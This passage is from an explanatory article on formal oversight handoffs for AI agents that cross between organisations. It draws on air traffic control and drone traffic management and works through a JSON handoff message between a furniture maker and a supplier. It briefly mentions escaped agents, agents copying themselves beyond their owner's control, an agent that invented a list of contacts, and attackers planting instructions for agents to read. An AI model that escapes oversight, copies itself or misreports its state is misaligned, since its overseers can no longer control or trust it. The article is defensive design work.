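| Its permissions and open restrictions | The Legacy's crew took a clearance for one altitude to cover the whole route to Manaus |
| Explicit acceptance | Near Zagreb in 1976, the upper-sector controller may have approved a climb but hadn't identified the aircraft |
| A recorded moment of transfer | In 2009, two Denver controllers didn't realise that Northwest 188 had never called them |
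| A default when no answer comes | In 2002, Karlsruhe's controllers had no rule for what to do when Zurich didn't answer |
| A tested channel back to the previous overseer | The hotline between Reagan National's tower and the Pentagon was dead for three years |

Current tools and proposals for AI agents mostly deal with identity and permissions. Hardly any deal with acceptance.

### Identity, permissions and state

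Many agents have no identity of their own. *Back to the Future*, by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes how users commonly share their passwords with agents. If the furniture maker did this, the supplier's log would list the purchasing employee as the buyer for the agent's orders, even if she was in a meeting at the time. Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it.

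Companies can already do much of this internally. A standard called SPIFFE gives each running program an identity that other programs can check, and OAuth 2.0 lets a user grant software limited access without revealing a password. But an ordinary access token works for anyone who holds it, so a thief can pose as the agent. An addition called DPoP makes the sender prove that it also holds a secret key.

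*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agent ID that would work across companies. It would identify one instance of an agent, meaning one running copy with its own history and tools, and could carry certificates about that instance. A separate step, identity binding, would link the instance to a person or company that can be held responsible for it. The link needn't be public. An intermediary could reveal the owner only to those with good reason to ask, as with a car's number plate. An OAuth token belongs to a single service, so it can't show that one agent caused trouble at three suppliers, or which agent created a sub-agent.

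Agreement on such IDs is some way off. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) asked in a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, what information an agent's identity must include and whether the identity should be fixed or change with each task. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and the centre is still inviting comments to help it decide the project's scope. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* describes the proposed demonstration as being for enterprise settings, so the demonstration may not settle how a supplier should treat an unknown company's agent. Reid and colleagues list identity standards among the missing infrastructure that their recommended controls depend on.

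An agent that has escaped won't present an ID. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes tracing such agents through the vendor that runs their model. The affected organisation plants distinctive text, called a canary, where the agent will read it, and the vendor searches its records for that text. Simple canaries worked almost perfectly on real agents when nobody was trying to evade them. For hostile operators, the paper proposes canaries that rely on meaning, which survive paraphrasing. If Hugging Face had planted canaries in its files before July 2026, it could have asked the few leading developers to search for them, and might have identified OpenAI days earlier. The method depends on the vendor's cooperation, so it wouldn't help with a model that the agent's owner runs privately.

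Permissions need protection too, or an agent could claim broader powers than its owner gave it. SpruceID, an identity company, recommended to NIST that permissions be cryptographically signed documents that any system can check. Developers are also working on Transaction Tokens, which carry authority along a chain of agents and narrow it at each step. If the purchasing agent could spend £3,000 and delegated the shipping, the shipping agent might receive authority to spend £200 on freight and nothing else.

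The agent's state is harder to establish. Gaube and colleagues note that a person can take over safely only with enough awareness of the situation. A signature doesn't help, because a false statement can have a valid signature. Each fact in a handoff should therefore come with its source and the time it was last checked. "No order placed" is more reliable coming from the purchasing database than from the agent. The FAA has a similar rule for doubtful data. If an aircraft's label shows a warning code such as "FAIL" or "NONE", the controller must speak to the receiving controller before transferring the aircraft.

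### Acceptance, silence and the way back

An agent using the A2A protocol can accept a task without anyone agreeing to watch it. The closest thing to an overseer's acceptance is a registry that names someone accountable for each agent. Enterprise Security Tech describes official guidance that recommends keeping a registry of active agents and lists "orphaned agents", which have broad permissions but no clear owner, as a risk. Unlike a registry entry, which shows who ought to be watching an agent, an acceptance would show that this person had agreed to watch it during a particular job.

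Tracing tools already record when each step happens. For a handoff, both overseers would also have to log the same transfer number and time, so that neither could later assume the other had been in charge.

The most relevant official advice on silence and on the channel back is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It advises them to decide in advance how to respond to defined scenarios, automate the response, be able to stop an agent quickly, run drills, and create a channel through which affected outsiders can report incidents.

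Hugging Face could have used such a channel in July, but only if it had known to contact OpenAI. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The practices include coordinating with affected parties, but they are voluntary, and a company faces no penalty for ignoring them.

### A complete message

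Suppose the furniture maker and its supplier agree to use all seven elements. Before the purchasing agent signs in to the ordering platform, the furniture maker's software sends this offer:

```json
{
  "transfer_id": "FM-0418",
  "type": "offer",
  "sent_at": "2026-12-07T10:00:00Z",
  "from": "Furniture maker, purchasing desk",
  "to": "Supplier, order monitor",
  "agent": {
    "instance_id": "fm-purchasing-17",
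    "owner": "Furniture maker",
    "public_key": "[key]",
    "other_running_copies": 0
  },
  "task": "Buy 4,000 single hinges for delivery by 14 December",
  "state": [
    {
      "fact": "No order placed",
      "source": "purchasing database",
      "checked_at": "2026-12-07T09:59:30Z"
    },
    {
      "fact": "Hinge model H-20 is suitable",
      "source": "agent's own report",
      "checked_at": null
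    }
  ],
  "permissions": {
    "allowed": ["search catalogue", "place one order"],
    "maximum_quantity": {"number": 4000, "unit": "single hinge"},
    "may_create_agents": false
  },
  "open_restrictions": [
    "Purchasing desk must confirm the hinge model before any order"
  ],
  "responsibilities": {
    "supplier": "Check each order against this message; block any breach",
    "furniture_maker": "Instruct the agent; answer questions; stop it if asked"
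  },
  "transfer": {
    "starts": "Agent's first signed request after acceptance",
    "ends": "Sign-out, or 2026-12-07T11:00:00Z at the latest"
  },
  "if_no_answer": {
    "wait_seconds": 5,
    "then": "Keep agent signed out; resend once; phone supplier"
  },
  "return_channel": {
    "phone": "01632 960018",
    "staffed_until": "2026-12-07T17:00:00Z",
    "last_tested": "2026-12-07T08:30:00Z"
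  },
  "signature": "[furniture maker's signature]"
}
```

The furniture maker's software fills in the message from company records, so the agent can't change its own limits. Only one fact comes from the agent. The message lists no time when that fact was checked, and under the open restriction, a person must confirm it.

This is closer to an air traffic point-out than to a full handoff, because the furniture maker can still instruct the agent. The supplier takes on only the duty of checking what the agent does on its platform. If a new overseer at the furniture maker took over the agent, for example at a change of shift, they would also take over the power to instruct it and responsibility for the whole job.

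### Accepted, refused or unanswered

The supplier's monitor first checks the signature and confirms that the platform can enforce every limit. At 10:00:02 it accepts, quoting the transfer number and adding the condition that the platform sells hinges only in boxes of ten. At 10:00:04 the agent signs in by sending a request authenticated with its own key, and both companies log that as the start. The request serves the same purpose as a pilot's first call on a new frequency. If it doesn't come within a minute, the acceptance lapses and the monitor alerts the purchasing desk, so the supplier can't keep assuming it has an agent that never contacted it.

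The purchasing employee confirms the hinge model. At 10:03 the agent repeats the old mistake, entering 4,000 in the quantity field. The monitor converts this to 40,000 hinges, compares it with the limit of 4,000, blocks the order and alerts the employee. She tells the agent to order 400 boxes. When the agent signs out, the monitor sends her a closing message with the order as it appears in the supplier's database, so she no longer depends on the agent's report.

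If the platform can't enforce a quantity limit, the monitor refuses the handoff and gives that as the reason. The agent is still outside the platform, so the furniture maker can place the order by phone, buy elsewhere, or send a new offer in which its own employee approves the order. Reasons should come from a fixed list, so that software can tell a temporary refusal, such as "try again at 14:00", from a permanent one.

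If no reply arrives by 10:00:05, the agent stays signed out. The furniture maker's software resends the offer under the same transfer number, so that the supplier doesn't mistake it for a second agent, and then asks the employee to phone. If the supplier had accepted but its reply was lost, it would expect an agent that never arrives, which does no harm. Letting the agent in on the assumption that the supplier had probably accepted would be much riskier, because there might be nobody watching it.

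The monitor could also stop responding after the agent has started. The agent can wait if it is making a simple purchase. But if the job has a step the agent can't undo, such as the earlier switch of hinge suppliers, the message would have to name the overseer who decides whether to finish or go back.

### How competing drone services share airspace

Drone delivery companies already coordinate their aircraft without a shared controller. Each operator uses a traffic service, either its own or another company's. The services compete for customers, but they follow a common technical standard, ASTM F3548-21, and exchange flight plans.

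A plan consists of blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time. *An Overview of the Drone Open-Source Ecosystem* (2021) describes the open-source registry that services use to find each other's plans. A service queries the registry for plans that overlap a given block in space and time, and the registry returns the services to contact. The registry does not store the flight data itself, according to *Permissioned Blockchain in Advanced Air Mobility* (2025).

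*UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios* (Jessen, 2025) explains how the services avoid approving two clashing plans at once. Every plan has a version number, and a service submitting a new plan must include the numbers of the nearby plans it checked. If another service has since registered or changed a nearby plan, those numbers are out of date and the submitting service has to check again. The first acceptable plan to reach the registry gets the space, and any later plan that clashes with it has to change.

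Jessen, of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, simulated a city in which a sudden airspace restriction forced 40 flights to replan within 30 seconds. So many plans were changing that services had to keep repeating their checks, and the slowest 5 per cent took nearly 30 seconds or more. A drone already in the air had 60 seconds to get a new plan before declaring an emergency procedure, so checking could use up half of that time. One flight from the service with the slower connection always lost its place until Jessen slowed the faster service down. The simulation covered one scenario with two services and no negotiation, but it shows that a rule that applies equally to every service can still favour the one with the better network.

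The FAA (2024) first authorised several commercial drone operators to share airspace near Dallas, with the industry managing the traffic under FAA oversight. *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery* (McNabb, 2026) gives Flytrex's results for January and February 2026. The two companies made about 8,000 deliveries in two shared areas, flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days, and had no conflicts. One of Wing's sites was only 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's area.

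These are the company's own figures. Even if they are exact, 8,000 flights without a conflict are statistically compatible with a true rate as high as about one conflict in 2,700 flights. They also don't show how many conflicts there would have been without the system. Besides keeping their plans apart, drones need a way to coordinate when wind or a fault takes them off those plans. *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026) finds that current designs don't define the radio channel, message format or authentication for this coordination.

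In the drone system, each drone keeps the same overseer for the whole flight, so there is no handoff. The services exchange only the information needed to keep drones apart. Companies could use the same approach for AI agents that share a resource. If ten purchasing agents were trying to buy a supplier's last 5,000 hinges, each could register the quantity it planned to buy, and the platform could reject any order based on an old stock figure. This would prevent clashes between agents, but the supplier would still need the quantity limit from the handoff message to check whether an order matched what the customer wanted.

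A regulator also decides which drone operators may take part. No regulator does this for agents on the open web, so an equivalent registry would miss any agent whose owner chose not to join.

### Where the comparison with aircraft breaks down

AI agents differ from aircraft in at least five ways that matter for a handoff.

| An AI agent can | Defeats | Changes | Leaves intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy itself | Identity, if a copy runs beyond its owner's control | Identity and permissions, which must cover each copy | Acceptance and the channel back |
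| Act in several jurisdictions at once | The rule of one responsible overseer at a time | Permissions and the moment of transfer, which need tracking for each platform | Identity |
| Cross in milliseconds | Acceptance by a person at each crossing | Acceptance and the default, which software must apply | Identity, permissions and the channel back |
| Move without any radar to show where it is | Independent checks of its state on the open web | State, which must come from other records | Acceptance and the moment of transfer |
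| Misreport its state | Any element that relies on the agent's word | State, which other software must supply | Identity and acceptance, if other software handles them |

Two copies of an agent may both hold the same key, like two aircraft answering to one call sign. The owner can reduce this risk by keeping the key in separate software that signs requests for only one instance, and the platform can reject a second session under the same ID. Neither precaution stops a hidden copy that uses somebody else's credentials. A handoff can't stop one either, so containment is needed. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore advise companies to restrict any channel through which an agent could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or run the model unmonitored.

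An agent working with three suppliers at once is easier to manage, but its limits add up. If each supplier separately accepts an agent that may buy 4,000 hinges, the agent could buy 12,000 without exceeding the limit in any one message. The furniture maker has to divide the total among its offers, because no supplier can see the others. The agent is also harder to stop. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) describes an agent that malfunctions across many services. One service can cancel the agent's access, but the agent can continue on the others. With a shared ID, several services could flag the same agent, and its owner could use the list of open transfers to warn the rest.

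Software can make handoffs quickly by applying rules agreed beforehand, as in the silent transfers between control units. An agent that hasn't started can also usually wait without risk, whereas an aircraft burns fuel while it waits. A slow answer to a handoff offer therefore delays the work but seldom makes it less safe, as long as the offer comes before any step that the agent can't undo.

The lack of an equivalent to radar is more serious, because neither the owner nor the platform can follow an agent everywhere. Partial substitutes exist inside the owner's systems. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend sending an agent's network traffic through a monitored gateway, and *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a platform with optional hardware monitoring. These could show that the agent had contacted the supplier, but not necessarily what happened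 there. The supplier's closing message provides that information if the supplier cooperates.

Controllers can receive false information too, like the radar reading of the Trident's altitude near Zagreb, but an agent in the AI Village invented a list of contacts, which a faulty instrument wouldn't do. A handoff that consisted only of an agent briefing the next overseer would therefore be unsafe, however complete the briefing looked. The procedure can still work, because an agent needn't supply any of the seven elements itself.

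### The case against formal handoffs

One objection is that handoffs would take too much time and effort. Sending the messages would delay an agent by only a minute a day, even with 30 crossings at two seconds each. Agreeing on the messages would be harder. If 50 companies negotiated separately in pairs, they would need 1,225 agreements. With a common standard, the 50 companies would only have to adopt one format, much as drone services adopted theirs, but the first few to adopt it would gain little. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem with agent IDs, which are useful only if others recognise them. They point out, though, that a company can benefit immediately from tools for intervening in its own agents' actions or undoing them.

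So companies could reasonably begin with handoffs between their own teams, and with the few partners whose systems their agents can seriously damage. An agent that only reads a public catalogue wouldn't need a full message. People also shouldn't have to approve every crossing, because they would soon stop reading the requests, as NIST warns too.

Handoffs can also leak secrets. The example message leaves out the £3,000 that the furniture maker is willing to pay, because a supplier that knew the figure might charge that much, so the furniture maker has to enforce the limit itself. But the message still reveals the quantity and the delivery date, which a supplier could use in bargaining. Chan and colleagues add that if somebody leaked the activity logs linked to agent IDs, attackers could identify valuable agents and plant malicious instructions on the sites they visit most. Short-lived IDs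 would reduce the risk, as would a registry that holds as little as the one for drone services. Both would also leave investigators with less information, unless each company kept its own records linking the IDs.

The most worrying objection is that a formal acceptance may make everyone feel safe while nobody is really watching. Chan and colleagues cite the precedent of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, perhaps because a certificate was most useful to sites with something to hide. A supplier could likewise program its monitor to accept every offer and ignore the limits.

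The furniture maker can test for this if the supplier agrees. It could occasionally have an agent attempt a harmless order that breaks the limits, then see whether the monitor blocks it and whether anyone calls the purchasing desk. A supplier that failed would lose the right to accept agents until it fixed the fault. The contract could also make the supplier pay for orders it had agreed to block but let through, which would give it a reason to refuse agents it couldn't watch.

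Testing can't answer every version of this objection, because the agents most likely to cause serious harm may never make an offer. If most legitimate agents identified themselves, a platform could give unidentified software less access, but NIST notes that businesses may struggle to tell a customer's agent from the customer. An agent with a stolen password could still sign in as a person and avoid the procedure. A company that adopts handoffs therefore still needs its full ordinary security, and its monitors should watch for agents that nobody has announced.
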